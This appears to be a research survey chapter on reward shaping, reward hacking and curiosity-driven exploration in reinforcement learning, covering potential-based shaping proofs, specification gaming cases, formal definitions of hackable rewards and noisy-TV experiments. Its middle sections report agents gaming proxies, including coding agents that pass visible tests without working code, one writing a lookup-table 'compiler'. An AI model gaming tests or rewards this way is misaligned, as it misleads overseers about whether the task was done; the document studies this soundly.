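So a reward that fails the test may still be safe, but its safety depends on facts about the environment that the designer has to check. The potential-based form is useful when the designer does not know those facts, as is usual in reinforcement learning, where the agent is supposed to discover how its environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later took up the case where the environment is known, and described all the changes to a reward that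 preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

### What happens at the end of an episode

The telescoping sum leaves two terms, and the argument holds only if the last one, γᴺΦ(s_N), vanishes. It does when the agent acts forever and γ is below 1. But many tasks end, and then the term remains. Its value depends on where the agent finishes and how long it takes to get there, and the agent can influence both.

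*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how shaping can lead an agent to the wrong goal. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two goals, each of which ends the episode. The first goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for entering the first goal and 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 for entering the second. It chooses the first goal, despite the lower task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

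This does not contradict the theorem. In the mathematical model, an agent that reaches a final state stays there forever and continues to receive shaping rewards. At the worthless goal, each further step would give it a shaping reward of 900 − 1,000 = −100. The discounted sum of these negative rewards is −900, which cancels the 900 the agent received for entering. If a training program ends the episode at the goal, the agent keeps the 900 because it never receives the negative rewards.

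The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In this example, entering either goal then earns no shaping reward, and the agent prefers 100 to 0. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the final move, but he later explained that this only moves the problem back one step. The sum of shaping rewards then stops at the state before the goal, so an agent that passes through a high-potential state just before finishing keeps the shaping reward it earned by getting there.

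Setting the final potential to zero can make the reward for the last move negative. If the goal in the loop example gave a reward of only 0.5, the agent would receive 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for entering it from B. That is still the right move, because the agent would receive −1 for going to C.

A bonus of 1 for every move shows why this condition matters. With γ = 0.9, it is the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = −10 in every state, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. In a task that never ends, the bonus adds 10 to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the four-by-four maze, however, the agent would never leave, because it gets a return of 10 by wandering forever and only 5.28, including the task reward, by leaving in six moves.

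The condition also covers episodes that end at a time limit. Grześ points out that the state in which such an episode ends counts as a final state for that episode, so its potential must be zero there. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in another episode. If the final potential is not set to zero, the amount an agent could gain by ending in the right place depends on the discount. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of a thousand moves, it could gain only about 0.00004 of the final potential, but without discounting it would gain all of it.

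The theorem also requires the γ in the shaping reward to be the same γ that the agent uses to discount its return. In the theorem's original form, the potential depends only on the state and does not change during training, but later researchers extended the idea to potentials that change with time or with the agent's history. Without discounting, Klassen's version also requires every policy to reach a final state eventually, because otherwise the sums might not settle on any value.

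Lu and colleagues extended the theorem to games with several players, where one player's optimal policy depends on what the others do. They therefore proved that potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Each player can have a different potential, as long as every potential is zero at the end of the game. Grześ argues that a non-zero final potential can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

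### Tests on small grids

The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. The best choice is Φ(s) = V*(s), the value of each state under an optimal policy. Shaping then makes the value of every state V*(s) − V*(s) = 0. An agent whose estimates all start at zero already has the right value for every state and only has to learn which actions are worse. Parr notes that value iteration, which calculates the values in a known environment, would finish after one round.

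A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so the practical question is whether a rough guess helps. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 and there was no discounting. An attempted move went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal could expect to gain about 0.8 cells per step. This suggested the potential

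Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves. The formula estimates how many steps remain, and its value at the goal is zero, as the condition on final states requires.

In most cells, a step that brings the agent one cell closer to the goal earns a shaping reward of 1.25. Including the reward of −1 for each step, an attempt to move toward the goal therefore earns 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0 on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2. Without shaping, both attempts earn −1, and the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn any difference between them. Ng and colleagues also tried 0.5Φ₀, which gives averages of −0.5 and −1.5. The agent still gets useful feedback after every step, but the average difference between a good attempt and a bad one is 1 instead of 2.

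In another test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags collected so far, n, and the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is the estimated number of steps needed. The journey has five legs, four to the flags and one to the goal, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through its current leg. The potential rises from −0.9t to −0.7t at the first flag and by another 0.2t at each later flag. An agent cannot farm these rewards, because it never loses a flag and so cannot collect the same one twice. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned estimate.

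*Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. Laud later proposed that shaping does this by shortening the *reward horizon*, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. An agent without shaping may have to wait until the end of the episode to learn whether a step was good. With a reward equal to the gain in value from one state to the next, it needs to look only one step ahead. Laud's experiments on a grid and with a simulated two-legged walker supported the prediction that a shorter horizon speeds up learning.

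A potential can be cruder than this and still be useful. Parr's example is an agent that balances a pole on a cart and gets a penalty only when the pole falls. At first, every position short of a fall looks equally good to the agent. If the potential is minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent quickly learns that tilting is bad.

Parr says that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping", but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that most robotics researchers still used ordinary shaping rewards. Most tests of potential-based shaping had been on grids and other simple systems. In the paper's tests of both kinds on a humanoid robot, the potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which made them easier to tune.

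### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora gave a simpler explanation of why potential-based shaping is safe. He compared two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but its initial estimates Q(s, a) are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s) for every action a in state s. He proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

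In the loop example, suppose the shaped agent's estimates all start at 0, while the other agent's estimates start at 1 for both actions at B and at 0 elsewhere. Both agents move from A to B. The shaped agent receives a reward of 0.9 and its estimates are 0, so its error is 0.9. The other agent receives no reward, but it values B at 1, which is worth 0.9 from A, so its error is also 0.9. Both then move from B to C. The shaped agent receives a reward of −1, so its error is −1. The other agent receives no reward, but it valued B at 1 and values C at 0, so its error is also −1.

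Wiewiora's proof repeats this comparison for an arbitrary step. The shaped agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other agent's estimates for the next state already include Φ(s′), and its estimate for the current state includes Φ(s). Writing these terms separately gives the same expression. Since the errors are equal on the first step, the estimates change by the same amount, so the errors are equal on the next step too.

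The agents also behave alike. In any state s, their estimates differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, so the best action and the gaps between actions are the same for both agents. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on those gaps. One such rule takes the action with the highest estimate except for an occasional random choice, and another chooses actions with higher estimates more often. Under any such rule, two agents with the same history have the same probability of taking each action next.

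Shaping of this form is therefore a first guess about the value of each state. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting estimates if it tries every action often enough and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate, so a wrong guess disappears with experience. The bonus for moving from A to B does not, because the agent receives it again on every lap.

Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent keeps its estimates in a table should fill the table with the potentials and leave the rewards unchanged. His result also covers Sarsa, the kind of algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. He thought that shaping might still be useful in environments with continuous states, where there is no table to fill, and left a careful analysis of that case to future research.

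The equivalence also shows how a bad potential slows learning. Suppose the maze has an alcove where the agent can wait, and the designer mistakenly gives it a potential of 10, although nothing in the maze is worth more than 1. The agent then learns as if its initial estimate of the alcove's value were 10. Waiting leaves the agent in the alcove, so with γ = 0.9, each update moves the estimate for waiting toward 0.9 times its current value. If each update corrects one tenth of the error, the estimate falls by only 1% per wait and takes about 300 waits to drop from 10 to 0.5. The agent does leave eventually, which is why Parr describes the damage from a terrible potential as limited.

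Guessing too low can be worse. If untried actions look worse than they are, the agent may settle for the first tolerable one and rarely try the others. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons showing that, when initial estimates are below the true values, the time an agent takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially when the estimates are optimistic and the environment is not random. Asmuth and colleagues applied the same idea to potentials in 2008, arguing, as Grześ recounts, that each state's potential should be at least as high as its true value. Shaping then preserves the optimism of algorithms such as R-max, which explores by treating any action it has not tried often enough as leading to a highly valuable state.

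## Score farming and the definition of reward hacking, 2016 to 2022

The 1999 theorem covers rewards that a designer adds to a known task reward. Many later experiments had no separate task reward, and the agent learned from a *proxy*, a score or measurement that stood in for what the designer wanted. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers collected dozens of cases in which an agent raised a proxy without doing the task, defined the problem mathematically, and began to test when it occurs.

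### The boat and the brick

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

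The targets in CoastRunners worked like a shaping reward, since a boat that followed the course would hit them. The flags in the 1999 grid experiment also marked a route, but the agent could collect each flag only once. The CoastRunners targets reappeared after being hit, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so no other reward outweighed the points from the lagoon.

A simulated robot arm exploited a reward that its designers had written. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave the arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm never learned the task, so they added smaller rewards for earlier stages. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimeters, compared with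 1 for stacking it. In the version that worked, the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

While the researchers were designing these rewards, the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's position from the wrong point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top once the brick is upside down. In another failure, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

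Popov and colleagues corrected these mistakes, and their trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The arm also learned without a shaping reward when they started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt and rewarded only a finished stack. This method needs an earlier agent or a person who can already do the task, but it gives the arm no extra reward to exploit.

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases from existing lists and other researchers. They called the behavior *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They considered finding a loophole a good sign when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, but a problem when the purpose is to get the intended task done. The collection showed that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of task, but not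 how often, because nobody had counted the rewards that worked as intended.

### How extra rewards go wrong

Many of these cases involve a loop that pays on every lap. The boat's circle is one, as was the bicycle's.

An agent can keep collecting reward without a loop if it finds a source of reward that never runs out. The agent that tosses a coin forever in the maze does this, as does an agent that watches a noisy TV.

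Other agents change when the episode ends. An agent that is rewarded at every moment can gain by delaying the end. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents received a high reward by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

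Penalties can have the opposite effect. Suppose the designer of the four-by-four maze penalizes the agent for every move to discourage dawdling, and a pit beside the start also ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per move, walking to the exit in six moves has a return of 0.12 and jumping into the pit has a return of −0.1. With a penalty of 0.2, the returns are −0.35 for walking and −0.2 for jumping, so the best policy is to jump. Jumping becomes the better policy when the penalty exceeds about 0.16.

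Finally, an agent can meet the condition that the program measures without doing what the designer intended, as the arm did by flipping the brick. This can also happen when people judge the agent's success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from human judgments of whether it had grasped an object. It hovered between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to have grasped the object.

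Potential-based shaping gives no net reward for loops or delays. It would also have prevented flipping the brick from becoming the best policy, because the mistake was in the reward for an intermediate stage, while the reward for a finished stack was sound. It does not help when the task reward itself measures the wrong thing, as in CoastRunners.

### A definition of hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares two rewards, such as a task reward and a proxy, in a fixed environment. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

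J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from one policy to the other raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an agent that increases its proxy return never does worse at the task.

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable because the robot may ignore the kitchen but never earns more by making the house worse. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

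Small differences in value can matter too. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each room it cleans, whatever the room is worth to the owner. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the rewards are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the rewards become hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than by cleaning only the kitchen.

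A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning every policy has the same return under it. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random. A proxy that is useful for training must therefore rank all policies exactly as the task reward does, or else some improvement under the proxy makes the agent worse at the task.

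A single choice between two actions shows why. Let the agent go right with probability p and left otherwise. Its expected reward is

J = r(left) + p × [r(right) − r(left)]

As p increases, J rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. If J changes in the same direction under both rewards, the rewards are equivalent. If it rises under one and falls under the other, they are hackable. If it stays the same under one of them, that reward is trivial.

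In larger environments the agent has many probabilities to adjust, but its expected return is still a sum of rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the agent receives it. If two non-trivial reward functions are not equivalent, some small adjustment of the probabilities raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. The theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, because the probabilities can still be adjusted slightly in every direction.

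It no longer holds when the set contains a limited number of separate policies. Suppose the agent has three actions, A, B and C, and the proxy treats B and C alike:

| Policy | Task reward | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.25, otherwise C | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the agent may choose only among the first three policies, the rewards are unhackable, since the proxy never reverses the order of two policies. The two rewards are not equivalent, because B and C are tied under the proxy but not under the task reward. Adding the fourth policy makes the rewards hackable, because it scores higher than always choosing B under the proxy but lower under the task reward.

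Skalse and colleagues published a proof that for any task reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the task reward, assuming only that at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this assumption is too weak. If an agent can only go left or right, every proxy agrees with the task reward, reverses it or is trivial, even when random choices are ruled out. The corrected theorem requires that the policies do not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state.

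Even the corrected theorem has limited practical use. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the proxy might omit most of what the designer cares about. Algorithms that learn by gradually adjusting probabilities also do not confine the agent to a finite list of policies.

### How the definition relates to policy invariance

Potential-based shaping is also safe under this definition. The shaping terms telescope, so they change every policy's expected return by the same amount. The shaping reward is therefore trivial on its own, and adding it to the task reward produces an equivalent reward, which the theorem allows.

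Other extra rewards can be hackable even when they leave the best policy unchanged. In the maze, an extra 0.1 for each move toward the exit was too small to keep the agent from leaving. One bad policy, starting in the cell beside the exit, paces back and forth forever, with a task return of 0 and a total return of 0.47. Another, starting in the same cell, walks into the wall 95% of the time and leaves the rest of the time, with a task return of 0.34 and a total return of 0.38. The second policy is better at the task but has the lower total, so the rewards are hackable, even though an agent that trained long enough would follow neither policy.

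Skalse and colleagues wanted a definition that covers bad policies because agents often fail to reach the best one and their behavior can change suddenly during training. But they acknowledged that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy that does well at the task and badly under the proxy as evidence of hackability. An agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy if it is complicated. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stressed that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and particularly strict.

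Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition has to allow for imperfect proxies, because designers almost never have perfect ones. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy gets. This definition fits the boat well, because hitting more targets plausibly correlates with getting further along the course among boats that are racing, but that correlation disappears in the lagoon.

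The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize the agent for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that such a penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a proxy more closely correlated with that reward needs a weaker penalty. Developers of language models already penalize a model for choosing different actions from the base policy. In tests that included traffic control, blood glucose and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by also penalizing differences in the states the agent reaches. However, an agent held close to the base policy may miss good strategies that nobody has tried.

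### Whether more capable agents hack more

Krakovna and colleagues had warned that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. Pan and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards. Some gave the designer's aims the wrong weights, some replaced an aim with a different measure, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

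In one traffic task, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward depended on the average commute time, and the proxy reward depended on the average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. Commute times also rose because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

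The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these the agent's behavior changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Most proxies correlated positively with the true reward, so a designer who checked the correlation early in training might have seen nothing wrong. Longer training and finer control could also lower the true reward. Pan and colleagues concluded that, without countermeasures, hacking would probably become more pronounced as developers used more computing power.

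The researchers wrote the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The result can also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks gave patients more insulin and reduced their health risk, but this counted as a failure because the true reward measured the cost of treatment. In Riverraid, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward, except for the agents that found the bug.

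Newer tests with language models suggest that size has the opposite effect. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set that tested the features together. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues measured hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. This difference was smaller for stronger models, though never zero.

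The difference grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of answers to the visible tests. The measure also counts honest failures, however, since a weak model that writes each feature properly but cannot make the features work together gets the same result as one that games the tests. This may explain part of the advantage of stronger models.

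*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models. Its 32-billion-parameter model still hacked in 11.9% of cases with an improved reward and clean training data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. It found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, and concluded that better exploration might not correct them either.

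The 2022 and 2026 results are compatible because the agents had different information. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the networks' only information about the task, so a larger network could use its extra capacity only to raise the proxy. A coding agent has both visible tests and a written description of what the program should do, and a stronger model can be better at passing the tests and at interpreting the description.

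## The noisy TV experiments, 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and three colleagues applied Schmidhuber's first idea, a reward for prediction error, to agents that learn from screen images. They tried to protect this bonus from noise by having the agent predict only what matters to it. In 2018, Pathak and other researchers put a curious agent in a maze with a television and let it change the channel, and the agent took far longer to learn its task.

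### Predicting what the agent can affect

An agent that sees images could predict the next image pixel by pixel and take the squared error as its bonus. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* illustrates the problem with this bonus by describing an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot model the breeze well enough to predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. A reward for learning progress would avoid this, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure progress.

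They wanted the agent to predict the things it controls, as well as things that it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. It should ignore everything else, including the leaves. Their design, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, learns what to ignore while the agent plays. After each action, it goes through four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the agent's view before the action and its view afterwards into two lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). These numbers are the *features* of the view. In the Doom and Mario tests, each list had 288 of them.
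2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model adjust to make such guesses more accurate.
3. A forward model receives only φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of that prediction:

F = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, η sets the scale, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences over all the features.

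The second step should filter out noise. When the agent turns left in a corridor, the walls shift to the right in its view. Their positions help the inverse model guess the action, so the encoder learns to represent them. Leaves outside a window move in the same way whatever the agent does. They don't help with the guess, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, the forward model doesn't have to predict them, and the agent gets no bonus for them.

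The filter can also remove things that matter to the agent. Another driver's car may hit the agent, but the car's movements may not help to infer what the agent just did. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* lists this as a possible drawback of the method, because the features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues tested the filter in the Doom maze where the goal was 270 steps away by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels had solved the same maze without noise but struggled when noise was added. In the 350-step version, without noise, the agent with the module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the pixel-predicting agent and an agent with no bonus never succeeded. The researchers also tried random numbers as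 the bonus, and none of those agents reached the goal even in the 270-step version. The module's success therefore came from what it measured, not merely from adding variation to the reward.

The white noise changed at every step no matter what the agent did, so the features should ignore it. The test did not include noise that the agent could switch on.

### Curiosity without a task reward

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, from August 2018, tested what an agent could learn from prediction error alone. The researchers, from OpenAI and two universities, used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents in the games received no task reward. The researchers used the game scores only to judge the results.

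They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because that signal can reveal much of the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive can get a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life returns the agent to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start many times and can predict it well, so it gets little bonus there. The curious agents therefore learned to avoid dying.

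The study compared four kinds of features. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a network that learns to compress images did reasonably well but were somewhat unstable. The action-guessing features from 2017 did well, and so did random features, which come from an encoder with random settings. Those settings never change, so the forward model has a steady target to learn.

The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with action-guessing features and in 70% with random features. It was ahead for most of training in about 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. Acting at random is a low standard, but the curious agents had no information about the score.

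The researchers attribute this to game designers, who guide human players by showing them new things as they make progress. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. In Super Mario Bros., the agent can't predict the details of a new area until it gets there. The 2017 agent, trained only on curiosity, had crossed just over 30% of the first level. The 2018 agent trained for much longer with a better algorithm, and when it learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once, it discovered 11 levels.

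This advantage disappears in games where the score has little to do with novelty. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one. The study attributes such failures either to a weak link between exploration and score or to inefficient exploration.

An agent's attraction to unpredictable images may even raise its score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* (2018) reports that the curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI's researchers thought that the scoreboard attracted the agent. The scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so it worked much like a noisy TV that came on only when the agent played well.

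In Pong, the curious agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it, even against the built-in opponent. When the agent controlled both paddles, its rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator. The emulator began cycling through random background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the agent's play collapsed. This is not good evidence that the agent was seeking random changes, because it had been earning a bonus from the rallies and could not control the colors once they appeared.

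### A television in the maze

The same study then tested the noisy TV in a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, plus the curiosity bonus. Without a TV, agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

The researchers added a TV to the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the TV to a random channel. The TV drastically slowed learning with both the action-guessing features and the random ones, though some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough. The researchers said they built the maze because they had not seen the effect in their experiments on games. Their result demonstrates the problem, but a single maze is too little evidence to measure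 how common it is.

Random features were not designed to filter out noise, so their failure is expected. The action-guessing features fail because changing the channel is now one of the agent's actions. The inverse model can detect that action only from the change in the picture on the screen. If each view is a single image, the features can reveal the change only by taking different values for different channels. The encoder therefore learns to represent the channel. The forward model can't predict which channel comes next, so every press of the remote control earns a bonus.

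Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has seen every show on every channel still cannot predict which one will appear at the next press.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls this *action-triggered noise*, as opposed to *state noise*, which is present whether or not the agent acts. The researchers tested the features from 2017 against action-triggered noise in a simple environment where a car drives back and forth in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. An agent with action-guessing features explored 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control and 12.8% with it, a fall of 86%. Exploration fell by 12% to 64% with six other methods. The freezing may explain part of every fall, since a car that does not move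 explores nothing, but all seven methods were tested with the same control.

### Firing at walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues soon overstated the result of the maze test in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), writing that the agent in the 2018 study "learns to switch channels forever". That describes an agent stuck at the TV, but some runs eventually reached the goal.

Savinov and Lillicrap's own experiments included a case without a TV. They were testing a different bonus, based on a memory of what the agent had already seen, and used the 2017 module for comparison. The agents had to find goals in randomly generated 3D mazes, where the standard actions included firing a laser-like gadget. Firing was useless for the task, but the agent with the module kept firing at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the marks on the wall are predictable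 in theory, but that predicting them takes more physics than the agent's model captured.

When Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward, the firing became more prominent. The curious agent explored less than an agent with no reward at all, scoring 72 against 191 on a measure of how much of the maze each agent covered. Removing the gadget raised the curious agent's score only to 87, while the other agent scored 217. The researchers suspected that the curious agent was staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

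They also covered a quarter of the agent's view with a TV. In some tests the picture changed at every step, and in others only when the agent used a special action. The table gives the average task reward in the harder mazes, where each visit to a goal was worth 10.

| Picture on the TV | No bonus | Curiosity bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No TV | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Noise that changes at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 |
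| Noise that changes when the agent acts | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| One of 3 pictures, when the agent acts | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| One of 30 pictures, when the agent acts | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The curiosity bonus helped when there was no TV and hurt in every test with one. But the TV also lowered the reward of the agent without a bonus, from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6 in the easier mazes, although that agent had no reason to watch the screen. Random pictures evidently make it harder to learn from images, so the curiosity bonus does not account for the whole loss.

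The second row of the table fits poorly with the 2017 argument. The agent could not affect this noise, so the features should have excluded it, yet the curious agent's reward fell by almost half while the other agent's did not fall. Results varied a good deal between runs, but the perfect score in the Doom maze may be due more to that maze than to a general ability to handle uncontrollable noise.

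### Why the TV can be worth more than the goal

A TV that picks between two channels at random is another fair coin. If the channels count as 0 and 1, the forward model's expected squared error cannot fall below 0.25. More generally, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) show in *Curiosity-Critic* that a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and the error that remains is the distance of the actual outcomes from that average. They also show that using the whole error as a bonus, as the 2017 module does, amounts to assuming that this remaining error is zero.

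In an ordinary room, the remainder is zero or close to it, so the bonus fades as the agent learns what the room looks like. In an extreme case from the 2017 experiments, an agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. continued training on the third and reached a point it could not get past. It already knew everything before that point, so it received almost no bonus, and its play gradually got worse.

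Now suppose that the agent has learned the whole maze, that the TV is beside it, and that γ is 0.99. Each press of the remote control is worth 0.25β on average, where β is again the weight of the bonus. Pressing forever is therefore worth

0.25β × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.25β/(1 − 0.99) = 25β

If there are 20 moves before the one that reaches the goal, the reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The TV is worth more when 25β exceeds 0.82, which happens when β is above about 0.033. The threshold falls quickly as the goal gets further away:

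| Moves before the one that reaches the goal | Value of the goal | β at which the TV wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| 270 | 0.066 | 0.0027 |
| 350 | 0.030 | 0.0012 |

This is a problem because designers add a curiosity bonus precisely when the goal is far away. Watching for a while and then leaving can't earn a higher return than the better of watching forever and leaving at once, because its return is a weighted average of their returns.

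The calculation assumes one unpredictable number on the screen, but a real screen has more. If the features recorded 100 independent black or white pixels, the error would be 25 per press instead of 0.25, and the threshold for a goal 20 moves away would fall from 0.033 to 0.00033. However, features that recorded only a little of the picture would make the TV less attractive to the agent.

The units of the bonus can also change during training. The August 2018 study divided its bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of bonuses varied. This keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it means the study's weight of 0.01 for Atari games cannot be compared directly with the thresholds in the table.

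The calculation also assumes that the episode ends at the goal. If the agent instead goes back to the start and its return keeps accumulating, it can collect the reward on every 21st move. The goal is then worth about 4.3 instead of 0.82, and the TV is worth more only when β is above 0.17.

Finally, the calculation compares two policies that the agent already knows. An agent that is still learning gets a bonus for every unfamiliar room, which early on may be larger than the bonus for the TV. It might therefore find the goal before the TV has much influence on its behavior, or it might find the TV first and spend most of its training there.

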